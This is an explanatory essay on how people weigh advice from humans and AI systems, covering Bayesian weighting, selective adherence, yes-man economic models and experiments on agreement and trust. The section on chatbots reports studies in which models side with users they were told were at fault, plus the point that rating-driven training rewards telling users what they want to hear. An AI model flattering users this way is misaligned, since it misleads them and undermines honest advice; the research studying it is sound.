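A person who gives distant advice less weight isn't necessarily being stubborn. Suppose the buyer expects to sell 100 cases of a product and the system gives a different number. If both sets of errors are independent and centred on the truth, and she knows how large each tends to be, the best weight for the advice is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_a^2}$$

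where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of her own errors (their typical size) and $\sigma_a$ is that of the adviser's. The distance between the two estimates does not appear in the formula. If she and the system are equally accurate, she should go halfway whether they differ by 5 cases or 50.

The distance between her estimate and the system's matters when she doesn't know how accurate the system is. Suppose both make errors that follow a bell curve. Hers have a standard deviation of 10 cases, and she thinks the system's are equally likely to have a standard deviation of 10 or 50. A system as accurate as she is would almost never be 60 cases away from her, but a poor one often would, so a gap that large is strong evidence that the system is poor.

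| Gap between the two estimates | Chance that the system is a good one | Best weight for its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 74% | 0.38 |
| 30 cases | 31% | 0.18 |
| 60 cases | Under 1% | 0.04 |

Here a tenfold drop in weight involves no bias. She is using her own estimate to judge the adviser, which is reasonable because she knows how reliable her estimate is.

The conclusion reverses if she is sure of the adviser and unsure of herself. With those two levels of certainty swapped in the example, the best weight for the advice rises from 0.62 at a gap of 10 cases to 0.96 at 60. Yaniv similarly suggests that his knowledgeable students took a large disagreement to mean that the adviser was wrong, while the others took it to mean that they were wrong themselves. That would explain why the less knowledgeable students didn't discount distant estimates from real people.

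This account can't explain why people ignore the closest advice, since in the example the best weight to give advice keeps rising, to about 0.40, as the gap shrinks to nothing. People probably ignore it because adjusting isn't worth the trouble, as moving 40% of the way across a gap of five cases changes the order by only two. The account also doesn't justify how little weight Yaniv's students gave to advice overall, since the advisers were as accurate as the students.

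Following agreeable advice more often is not enough to show bias, because a sensible buyer and a prejudiced one would both follow advice close to their own opinion more than advice far from it. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary whether the advice fits a belief that is irrelevant to whether the advice is right.

### Three teachers and two jobs

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran such an experiment on teachers' contracts. Participants played board members of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score,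 a 4, never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to choose between trusting the scores, which meant letting her go, and trusting the evaluations.

The first study tested 605 citizens for automation bias. Participants followed the score 11.5% of the time when it came from the algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Most instead dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation, even though the instructions described the scores as 95% accurate.

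The second study, with 904 citizens, also tested selective adherence. For some participants, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. For the others, the teacher with the score of 4 was named El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. Nothing else about her changed. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against El Amrani and 8.6% when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch surname.

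The evidence is weaker than that comparison suggests. The percentages correspond to 47 of 383 people and 35 of 409. The difference is significant (p = .042) in a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered that prediction in advance, but a two-sided test gives p = .083. When they excluded participants who had misread the task, the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant.

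The gap was also much larger for human advice. Participants who believed consultants had set the scores followed them 12.9% of the time against El Amrani and 6.2% against the others, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% for the algorithm. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance (p = .147), and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people adhere selectively to both kinds of advice. But the results for the algorithm alone show little sign of this.

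The study also had no participants who decided without seeing a score. Some may have been prejudiced enough to let El Amrani go whatever her score was, and the analysis counts them as people who followed the advice. The study therefore can't show whether stereotypes made people more receptive to the score or settled the decision by themselves. A third group, with the same names and evaluations but no scores, would have shown how often each happened. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite American experiments that did compare predictions made with and without an algorithm. Lay participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

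The third study repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found the opposite. Among those of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the score against El Amrani and 8.3% followed it against a teacher with a Dutch surname (p = .02, two-sided). The civil servants also followed the algorithm less often than the consultants did (4.8% vs. 8.6%).

Between the two studies, the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent. The survey went out about three weeks after the resignation. A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. They acknowledge that civil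 servants answering a survey from a panel linked to the government may instead have wanted to look unprejudiced. All of them answered after the scandal, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

If the scandal did cause the reversal, then selective adherence depends on what people are worried about at the time as well as what they believe, so a company can't measure it once and keep subtracting the same amount from the acceptance rate.

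### Doctors who already agreed

Acceptance is easier to interpret when the same people also decide without advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for patients from real hospital records who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each clinician handled one patient without help and three with a recommendation from an AI model that had learned from past cases. Sepsis often has no agreed right treatment, so the researchers measured agreement rather than accuracy.

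Clinicians chose the AI's recommended treatment about 42% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 33% of the time when they didn't. So about four-fifths of what a log would record as acceptance is agreement that would have existed anyway. The nine-point difference could easily be chance, since clinicians made only 24 decisions without advice. The overlap is striking because Sivaraman and colleagues had deliberately picked moments where the AI recommended something clinicians had not usually done. Even so, for two of the four patients, most of the senior physicians who decided without help chose exactly what the AI recommended.

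The clinicians also thought aloud, so the researchers could hear how they used the advice. Seven never let it affect a decision. Twelve accepted only parts of it, such as the fluids but not the vasopressors, or agreed with the drug but waited a couple of hours to give it. Three accepted or rejected the whole recommendation depending on how sure they already were, and two always accepted some of it. Clinicians saw a recommendation in 72 cases, and about 30 of their decisions matched it, but the transcripts showed them changing the whole decision to match the AI in 12. Thinking aloud won't catch every influence, but the gap is large.

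Many clinicians compared the recommendations with what they already thought was good practice. Eight said they expected the AI to follow the standard sepsis guidelines, which recommend fluids before vasopressors. Unlike a surname, that belief is relevant to whether the advice is right. But the AI might have been right to depart from the guidelines, and nobody in the study could know whether it was.

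### When contradiction moves people most

The best evidence against the idea that people mainly listen to advice they agree with comes from an experiment on beliefs. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (DGP stands for data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people learn from a source when they don't know how it arrives at its messages. For each of 160 photographs of faces, 377 participants in the United States stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI assistant's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and then stated the probability again. Accurate answers raised their chance of a bonus.

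Participants who were nearly certain hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed with them, but changed them more than anyone else when it disagreed. Those who were close to undecided changed theirs by an intermediate amount. On average, people who put the probability that someone was over 21 above about 62% didn't react to an "Over 21" verdict, and people who put it below about 31% didn't react to "Under 21". The main patterns held whether or not participants had been told how accurate the AI was.

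The participants' reactions differed from what Bayes' rule recommends for an adviser of known accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, whichever age group the person belongs to. Someone who is undecided should go from 50% to 80% on an "Over 21" verdict, a move of 30 points. Someone who is 95% sure that the person is over 21 should fall only to about 83% on an "Under 21" verdict, a move of 12 points. The participants instead moved more when the AI contradicted a confident belief than when they were undecided. Kovach and colleagues found a better fit with a rule in which people keep their belief if it is consistent with the message, and otherwise move part of the way to one that is. This would explain why participants didn't react when the AI agreed with them. Someone who is 90% sure that a person is over 21 already agrees with "More likely Over 21", so under this rule she keeps her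 belief. She also has only ten points left to move up.

The result can be consistent with people favouring advice that suits them, because changes in belief and changes in choice are different measures. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure that her patient needs fluids. The AI disagrees, and her confidence drops 25 points to 70%. She still gives fluids, so a log records an override. A colleague who is 55% sure hears the same advice, and his confidence drops only 10 points to 45%. He changes the treatment, so the log records an acceptance. Contradictory advice can therefore change belief most in the people who are least likely to change their choice.

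In the sepsis study, one of the clinicians who never changed a decision because of the AI said its recommendation had made them question their plan and think more about starting vasopressors than they otherwise would have. A record of final choices would not show this.

Yaniv's more knowledgeable students also gave the most distant advice the least weight, meaning they closed the smallest share of the gap between their estimate and the advice, but they moved the most years in response to it. Schultze and colleagues likewise found that people kept moving further as the advice got further away, even where the weight had begun to fall. So whether people listen more to advice that agrees with them depends partly on whether researchers measure how far people moved or what share of the gap they closed.

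### Pension savers

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of advice without counting prior agreement as influence. They asked 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative, and could revise their allocation. A bonus depended on how the chosen portfolio performed.

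The researchers placed every portfolio on a line from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. They assigned the recommendations at random, so without advice the two groups should have had about the same average position, and the gap between their final averages is the effect of receiving one recommendation rather than the other. The gap was 37% of the distance between the two recommended portfolios, a figure they call pass-through. If everyone had ignored the advice, it would have been about zero, even if many participants had started with portfolios similar to one of the recommendations.

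Participants' individual changes are consistent with that figure. After seeing the advice, 81% revised their portfolio, moving about halfway to the recommendation. Hardly anyone accepted it in full, so a log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would have missed these partial changes. The advice changed how much risk people took on, but it did not detectably improve their expected return for the amount of risk.

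Participants' opinions of their own choices seemed to matter too. Some wrongly believed that their first portfolio was clearly better than the AI's. They revised theirs as much as everyone else, but less of the revision went towards the recommendation. This part of the study is the closest to selective adherence but also the least certain, because Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, and some participants may have formed them to justify what they had already done.

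Pass-through compares one recommendation with another rather than with no recommendation, so it misses any effect the two share. It is also an average, so it can't identify which savers the advice influenced.

### One buyer, three answers

The result can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose the buyer initially estimates 100 cases for each of three products, and the vendor again counts a recommendation as accepted if the order is within 5% of it.

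| Product | Her estimate | Recommendation | Her order | Accepted? | Weight of advice | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | 100 | 104 | 100 | Yes | 0 | 0 cases |
| Toasters | 100 | 120 | 110 | No | 0.50 | 10 cases |
| Heaters | 100 | 160 | 115 | No | 0.25 | 15 cases |

Judged by acceptance, only the advice on kettles succeeded, although it was the only advice that had no effect on the buyer's order. Weight of advice ranks the toasters first, and the change in her order ranks the heaters first. Acceptance measures how often her final order matched the system's recommendation. Weight of advice measures how she divided her trust between her own estimate and the system's, which would interest a psychologist studying her. The size of the change matters to the chain because cases cost money, just as a shift in belief matters to someone deciding how much to bet.

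The last two columns both depend on an estimate she gave before seeing the recommendation. If she had seen the recommendation first, her "own" estimate might already have moved towards it. The table also doesn't include sales figures. If the shops sell 90 heaters, the recommendation that changed her order the most will also have left her with the most unsold stock.

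## Do people rate an adviser that agrees with them as a better adviser?

A buyer who uses the same system every quarter forms an opinion of it, and that opinion affects how much she heeds its next forecast, whether she renews the contract and how she rates it when the vendor asks. She starts forming this opinion before the sales figures arrive, and until then she has little to go by except how often the system agreed with her.

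### Why a sensible client might

Suppose the buyer is 80% sure that demand for heaters will rise and asks a consultant for a second opinion. She thinks he is equally likely to be an expert, who is always right, or a novice, who is right 60% of the time. She assumes he will say what he believes.

An expert says "rise" whenever demand is going to rise, which she thinks has an 80% chance. A novice says "rise" if demand is going to rise and he gets it right, or if it is going to fall and he gets it wrong. That comes to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. If the consultant says "rise", the chance that he is an expert is therefore

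$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.56} \approx 59\%$$

If he says "fall", which an expert would do 20% of the time and a novice 44%, the chance that he is an expert drops to 31%. Even without vanity, she thinks better of him for agreeing with her because she considers a fall unlikely. A person who forecasts one is therefore more likely to be wrong. Repeating the calculation for other levels of certainty shows how much the result depends on how sure she was.

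| How sure she is of a rise | Chance he is an expert if he says "rise" | Chance he is an expert if he says "fall" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 59% | 31% |
| 95% | 62% | 11% |

If a person has no view of her own, she learns nothing about an adviser from his answer. If she is nearly certain, he gains 12 points by agreeing with her and loses 39 by disagreeing.

Now suppose the consultant is an expert who knows demand will fall, and he wants her to hire him again. If she will never find out whether demand fell, she will be 31% sure he is an expert if he gives the true answer and 59% sure if he gives the false one, so he does better by lying.

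If she does see the sales figures, a correct forecast raises her estimate to 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, whether he said "rise" or "fall". A wrong forecast lowers it to zero, because experts are never wrong. The expert therefore now does best by telling the truth.

The novice may still echo her. Suppose his own evidence points to a fall, but he knows that rises happen 80% of the time. Because his evidence is only 60% reliable, he still puts the chance of a rise at 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. He says "rise" because that is more likely to be right, and the buyer never hears about his contrary evidence.

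All this assumes that the buyer believes the consultant. If she realised that anyone who wants her business will say "rise" when she can't check, she would learn nothing about heaters or about him from hearing it. She would stop rewarding agreement, but she would still be paying for the advice.

### Economic theories of yes-men

Economists have modelled this problem in several settings. The models differ mainly in who judges the adviser and what that person eventually learns.

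Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models a worker who investigates something for his manager. The firm has no objective measure of his work, so the manager compares his findings with her own impression and pays him more when the two are close. This encourages him to work hard, since careful work tends to bring his findings closer to the truth and so to her impression. But the model also assumes that he has some idea of what she thinks, so the same pay scheme encourages him to shade his report towards what she expects. A firm that needs honest reports may do better to make his pay depend less on agreeing with her.

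Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro apply the idea to news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). Readers want accurate news but don't know how good an outlet is, and they update their opinion of it by Bayes' rule, as the buyer did with the consultant. Outlets want a reputation for quality because it brings them future readers, so they slant their reports towards what readers already believe. This can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant where readers get independent evidence about what happened.

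In *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen model an adviser who wants to look well informed. The client learns what happened and judges him by comparing it with his advice. The adviser still typically passes on only part of what he knows. The novice who keeps quiet about his evidence of a fall is a simple case.

None of these models depends on clients enjoying being told they are right. An AI system has no career to protect, but training it to raise users' ratings can give it the same incentive.

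### Agreement as a clue to accuracy

The consultant gave only one forecast, but over many forecasts a client can learn something about an adviser from how often they agree. When errors were independent, the buyer matched the 80%-accurate system on 620 of her 1,000 products and the 60%-accurate one on only 540, so she could rank the two without seeing any sales figures. Because some disagreements come from her own mistakes, she would underrate both if she treated the agreement rate as the accuracy rate, as Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) point out in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*.

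They tested whether people learn this way. In their first experiment, 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, said which held more, heard a virtual adviser's opinion and then gave a final answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual questions. Even without the tone, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers. Participants also tended to rate the more accurate advisers as more competent, though in the group without the tone the difference could be due to chance (p = .07).

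The advisers in that experiment reached their answers independently. In the second experiment, with 46 new participants, the computer set each adviser's chance of agreeing based on whether the participant's first answer was right. Participants were right on about 7 of every 10 questions. One adviser agreed with an average of 5.5 of the 7 right answers and 0.5 of the 3 wrong ones, so it was 80% accurate but agreed only 60% of the time. Another agreed with 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the wrong ones, so it agreed 80% of the time but was only 60% accurate. Of the other two advisers, one was high on both measures and the other was low on both.

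Without feedback, participants rated advisers that agreed with them more often as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. The advisers that agreed more often also had more influence, even when they disagreed. A history of agreeing with someone can therefore give an adviser more power to change that person's mind later.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar effect with AI advice. They asked 301 people to predict, from 22 facts about a speed date, whether one of the daters wanted to see the other again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then revise their own. The first 20 tasks were ones that people in a pilot study had felt sure about, and the researchers set the models' predictions to match the pilot majority's answer on 40%, 70% or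 100% of them.

All three models were right on 14 of the 20 tasks. The researchers kept accuracy equal by matching each disagreement on a task that most people got right with a disagreement on one that most people got wrong. The model that always agreed with the majority repeated its six errors, while the one that agreed 40% of the time corrected all six and made six others.

Participants then did ten more tasks, which they generally felt unsure about. All three models now gave identical predictions, but participants who had seen the always-agreeing model switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. They also followed its wrong answers more often. They rated it as more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, and trusted it more, although the models had differed only in how often they agreed with participants.

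Unlike in most cases, acceptance counts are a fair measure here, because random assignment should give each group about the same share of people who would have chosen the model's answer anyway.

### How sure people are

Pescetelli and Yeung think people weight each agreement or disagreement with an adviser by how sure they were of their own answer, rather than just counting agreements. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. The consultant example implies the same weighting, since an adviser who contradicts the buyer on a product she is 95% sure about loses far more of her trust than one who contradicts her when she is guessing.

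Lu and Yin's third experiment compared advisers with the same accuracy and the same overall agreement rate. One agreed more often when the participant was confident, one agreed more often when the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often either way. Lu and Yin report that people trust and follow an adviser more if it agrees with them mostly when they feel confident.

In their own test with AI advice, on 402 people, Lu and Yin separately varied whether participants' agreements and disagreements with a model fell on tasks people felt sure about. Neither factor had the simple effect they had predicted. Disagreeing with the model on confident tasks reduced reliance only among participants whose agreements had also been on confident tasks. Lu and Yin suggest that people treat a confident disagreement as an obvious mistake by the model, but an agreement they were unsure about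 as a sign that the model thinks as they do. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin kept only the 308 people who had agreed on at most 8 of the first 12 tasks. This weakens the analysis, because the groups are no longer strictly random when people are selected by something that happened during the experiment.

Certainty may also explain why one study found almost no effect of agreement on reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. (Homophily is the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself.) The researchers trained two equally accurate models that sometimes disagreed. On ten hard cases, they chose which model's prediction to show each participant so that the algorithm agreed with some participants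 on nine cases, with others on five and with the rest on one.

On 15 further cases, people who had experienced more agreement did not rely on the algorithm noticeably more. The choice of cases is the most likely reason this result differs from the speed-dating study. Lu and Yin created agreement on tasks where people were sure, whereas Fogliato and colleagues used cases where fewer than 60% of earlier participants had given the same answer. People who are nearly guessing have no good reason to trust an adviser for matching their guess, as the top row of the table shows. But Fogliato's participants were only a little less confident on the hard cases than on the easy ones (3.5 against 3.9 out of 5), so this is probably not the whole explanation. They had also heard at the start that the algorithm was well calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities matched how often rearrests occurred, so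 they had less need of other clues about its quality.

Agreement did raise participants' ratings of their own predictive ability when they got no feedback. Those who had matched the algorithm on five hard cases rated themselves 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had matched it on one. Matching on nine cases added about 0.17 more, though that increase could be due to chance. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so the extra confidence had little to do with skill.

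### When people learn who was right

According to the theory, a client who learns the truth should judge advisers by accuracy and ignore whether they agreed with her. The experiments provide stronger evidence that clients judge advisers by accuracy than that they ignore agreement.

Lu and Yin repeated their speed-dating study with 466 people, but between the two parts they told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 tasks, without saying which answers were right. The model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those tasks, and had agreed with most people on either 50% or 80%. Participants then relied more on the more accurate models, and earlier agreement no longer increased their reliance.

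Among participants whose model had been 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more seemed to rely on it a little less, though the difference could be chance (p = .17). Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with a model start to doubt themselves when they learn it was usually right. They have reason to, because someone who matched an 80%-accurate model on only 10 of the 20 tasks can't have been right on more than 14, while someone who matched it on 16 was right on at least 12 and possibly all 20.

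Even after participants learned that the model was 80% accurate, those who had experienced more agreement with it still rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable, though they relied on it about as much as the other participants did. A developer who collected the ratings would conclude that people had found the agreeing model more useful.

Pescetelli and Yeung gave feedback on every question. Participants who heard the feedback tone could tell whether each adviser had been right, and accuracy had by far the largest effect on their ratings. But among equally accurate advisers, they still gave higher ratings to the ones that agreed with them more, and these advisers also influenced their answers more.

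In that experiment, agreement explained about 6% of the variation in competence ratings with feedback and 18% without, but each group had only 23 people, and a difference of that size could be chance (p = .17). There is much clearer evidence that feedback made people take accuracy into account than that it made them care less about agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people may value agreement for its own sake, which the economic models leave out.

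In the rearrest study, agreement did not raise the confidence of participants who learned each outcome. These participants also relied less on the algorithm. Among those whose predictions it had mostly contradicted, final predictions matched the algorithm's 66% of the time, compared with 76% among people who got no feedback. The algorithm was right about two-thirds of the time on past cases, and many participants had presumably expected better.

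Both kinds of feedback require a right answer that arrives soon enough to be useful. The buyer gets one every quarter, but Lu and Yin mention college admissions and matchmaking as cases where the answer takes much longer to arrive.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

People who ask a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a friend will probably never learn what the right answer was. The theory predicts that agreement will affect their rating of the adviser most in cases like this, and chatbots also agree most readily in these cases. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model tells users what they already believe or want to hear.

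Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed what users had done 49% more often, on average, than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

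They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked with a version that affirmed users about as often as commercial products do, and the others with one that didn't. Participants then rated how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

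| Experiment | Feeling in the right, with the flattering reply | Willingness to repair, with the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In both experiments in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more likely to say they would return to it. In the live chat, the difference in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. That gap is modest, but in the imagined conflicts participants preferred the flattering replies even though these sided with someone the forum had judged to be at fault.

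The smaller effects in the live chat are probably closer to what happens in ordinary use. People know much more about their own quarrels than about a paragraph they have just read, and the chatbot had to respond to whatever they brought up. But the effects are on intentions that people reported straight after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised.

All three experiments compared a chatbot that took the participant's side with one that didn't, and none included people who thought about the conflict without advice. So we can't tell whether the flattering chatbot made people surer of themselves or the other one made them less sure. If most people who recall a quarrel already think they were right, the flattering chatbot may have changed little, and the critical one may account for most of the difference.

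*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is an experiment whose design can separate these effects. Each participant makes some decisions with no chatbot, some after talking with an ordinary one, and some after talking with one instructed to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The decisions made without a chatbot provide the missing comparison.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a chatbot's default behaviour with an "objective" version and two flattering versions, one milder and one stronger. On a five-point scale, participants rated the default 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust on average, and the objective version 3.76 and 3.73. The default's ratings were not significantly different from those of the flattering versions, perhaps because it already agrees with people enough that more flattery adds nothing. But an instruction to be objective can also make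 a chatbot curt. Participants rated the objective version lower for respect too, so its manner may explain some of its lower satisfaction and trust ratings. Participants didn't talk longer with the flattering versions. Discussions averaged about 3.4 exchanges, and those with the objective version were slightly longer than the others.

These results fit the economic theory, in which people infer that an adviser who agrees with them is competent. They also fit the simpler explanation that people like to hear that they are right. The two explanations make different predictions about someone who knows that a chatbot agrees with everybody. If people value agreement only as a clue to competence, it should no longer raise that person's rating of the chatbot, which would have agreed whether or not it was competent. If people like agreement for its own sake, it should still raise the rating.

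People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without reducing its effect on them. This is evidence against the idea that people follow agreeable advice only because they have concluded that its source is competent. But Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering reply had a larger effect on participants who saw its source as more objective, as one would expect if people treat agreement as evidence. People probably follow agreeable advice partly because they judge its source to be competent and partly for other reasons.

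### Which adviser people pick

A higher rating doesn't always mean that people will choose the agreeable adviser when they have alternatives. *Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter, reviews research, mostly using political news, on where people look for information. It reports moderate evidence that people seek out sources likely to agree with them, and poor evidence that they avoid sources likely to disagree. Both kinds of evidence get weaker as the tasks become more realistic.

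*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* contains an apparent counterexample to the idea that people prefer agreement. In the study, 121 people read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. For each one, they saw replies from three AI advisers and chose which they would want to ask. One adviser recommended the option that fitted the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it told someone who valued friendship over achievement that staying home would help her sustain the friendship without overextending herself.

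Participants picked the third adviser most often (40%), followed by the one that matched both their values and their option (31%) and the remaining adviser (29%). People who ask for advice may want to hear a good case for an option they weren't going to choose, especially from someone who shares their values.

The preference is weaker than it looks because two of the three advisers recommended the option that fitted the participant's values, so someone choosing at random would have picked the dissenting adviser a third of the time. The study also left out a fourth possible adviser, one that recommended the opposite option for the other set of reasons. Without it, the results can't show whether people liked disagreement in general or only disagreement that appealed to their own values.

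The preference also faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates. Compared with the first part, choices shifted by about 13 percentage points from the dissenting adviser to the one that agreed on both counts, and no adviser was then clearly ahead. When the adviser would only be consulted, 12% of participants declined all three. That rose to 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act on their behalf. People may welcome disagreement when they make the decision themselves, and welcome it less from an adviser that might act on its opinion. But participants saw the advisers' replies only in the first part and had to guess how each would handle the new tasks, so the change may also reflect how much they knew.

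A more basic problem is that the third adviser may not have disagreed with what participants would actually have done. The researchers didn't ask participants what they would do in each dilemma. They inferred it from a 21-item questionnaire about values, and counted the option linked to the higher-scoring value as the participant's own choice. Someone who values friendship above achievement may still have decided to stay at home and finish the presentation, in which case the third adviser agreed with her.

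## Can we know what a person would have chosen before the advice affected them?

In most experiments so far, people answered once before they saw any advice, or decided some cases without it. Everyday systems rarely work like this. When the buyer opens her screen, the system's forecast already appears next to the product's name, so nobody has an earlier answer to compare with her final one. Asking her afterwards what she would have chosen doesn't settle the matter, because by then she has seen the recommendation.

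*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgement to move towards an answer seen beforehand. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1974, thought that people start from the value in front of them and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. Suppose that without the recommendation, the buyer would have forecast a fall in demand for heaters because the last two winters were mild. She sees "rise" first, looks for reasons why heaters might sell, remembers that a rival shop has closed, and enters "rise". If an analyst asks, she may sincerely say that she would have entered "rise" anyway, because she thought of the reason herself.

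In an echo, the system repeats the person's answer, whereas an anchored person adopts the system's. Either way, the two answers match and she feels the view is her own, but only anchoring changed her choice. An analyst who credits the system with every match gives it too much credit for echoes. But if the analyst excludes every match that the buyer calls her own, the heaters are excluded too, even though the system affected that choice, and harmfully if demand falls.

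### Why the final answer can't reveal the first one

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, model anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule. A person's odds on an answer are the product of what she believed beforehand, what the case in front of her suggests and what the AI's output suggests, each raised to a power. If we combine the first two into the buyer's own odds, this becomes

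$$\text{final odds of a rise} = \text{her own odds} \times (\text{odds that the system is right})^{\beta}$$

With β = 1 she gives the forecast the weight it deserves. With β above 1 she is anchored on it.

Suppose her own odds of a rise are 3 to 7, and the system, which is right 60% of the time, forecasts a rise. With β = 1, her odds become 3/7 × 1.5, or a 39% chance of a rise, and she stays with "fall". With β = 3, the chance is 59%, and she enters "rise". A colleague who leaned towards a rise from the start would also enter "rise". We would need to know what each of them thought beforehand to work out β, but we would need to know β to work out what they thought.

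Following the system isn't always a bias. If the system were right 80% of the time, she should switch even with β = 1. The recommendation's contribution is the same whether or not she is biased, since she would have entered "fall" without it.

People's accounts of what influenced them are also unreliable. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products sold on Amazon, such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product first from its description, then after reading either an AI summary of the customer reviews or four of the reviews, and again after reading the other. The researchers edited the summaries by hand to make them clearly positive or negative.

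The fitted model implies that the AI summary moved people's opinions towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Amazon shows its summary above the reviews, where it has more effect.

Participants also ranked how helpful each source had been. In about 28% of cases the AI summary had moved them more than the reviews, but they ranked the reviews higher. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. The ranking is an imperfect test of self-knowledge, because a person can be moved by something and still find it unhelpful. But a shopper who says she went by the reviews is making much the same kind of claim as a buyer who says she would have forecast a rise anyway. Wang and colleagues could check the shopper's claim only because they had her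 rating from before she read either source.

### Too little time to form a view

Some people accept a recommendation before they have worked out their own answer. Rastogi and colleagues tested this by varying how long people had to decide. They trained 47 participants to predict whether a student would pass a class, told them that an AI model was 85% accurate, and then gave them 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 students with the model's prediction in view.

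The researchers measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, which would normally count everyone who already held the same view. To avoid this, they took eight students whose results the model had predicted correctly and showed participants the opposite predictions, which anyone who had learned the task had reason to disagree with. Participants disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

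More time seems to weaken the anchor, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval allows a rise of anywhere from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points between the shortest and longest limits. Some of the rise may also have another cause. The reversed predictions were all wrong, so anyone who disagreed with one was right, and people with 25 seconds would probably have been right more often than people with 10 even if they had never seen a prediction. Nobody in the test did the task without one. To know what a hurried person would have chosen alone, researchers would have to hurry the comparison group too.

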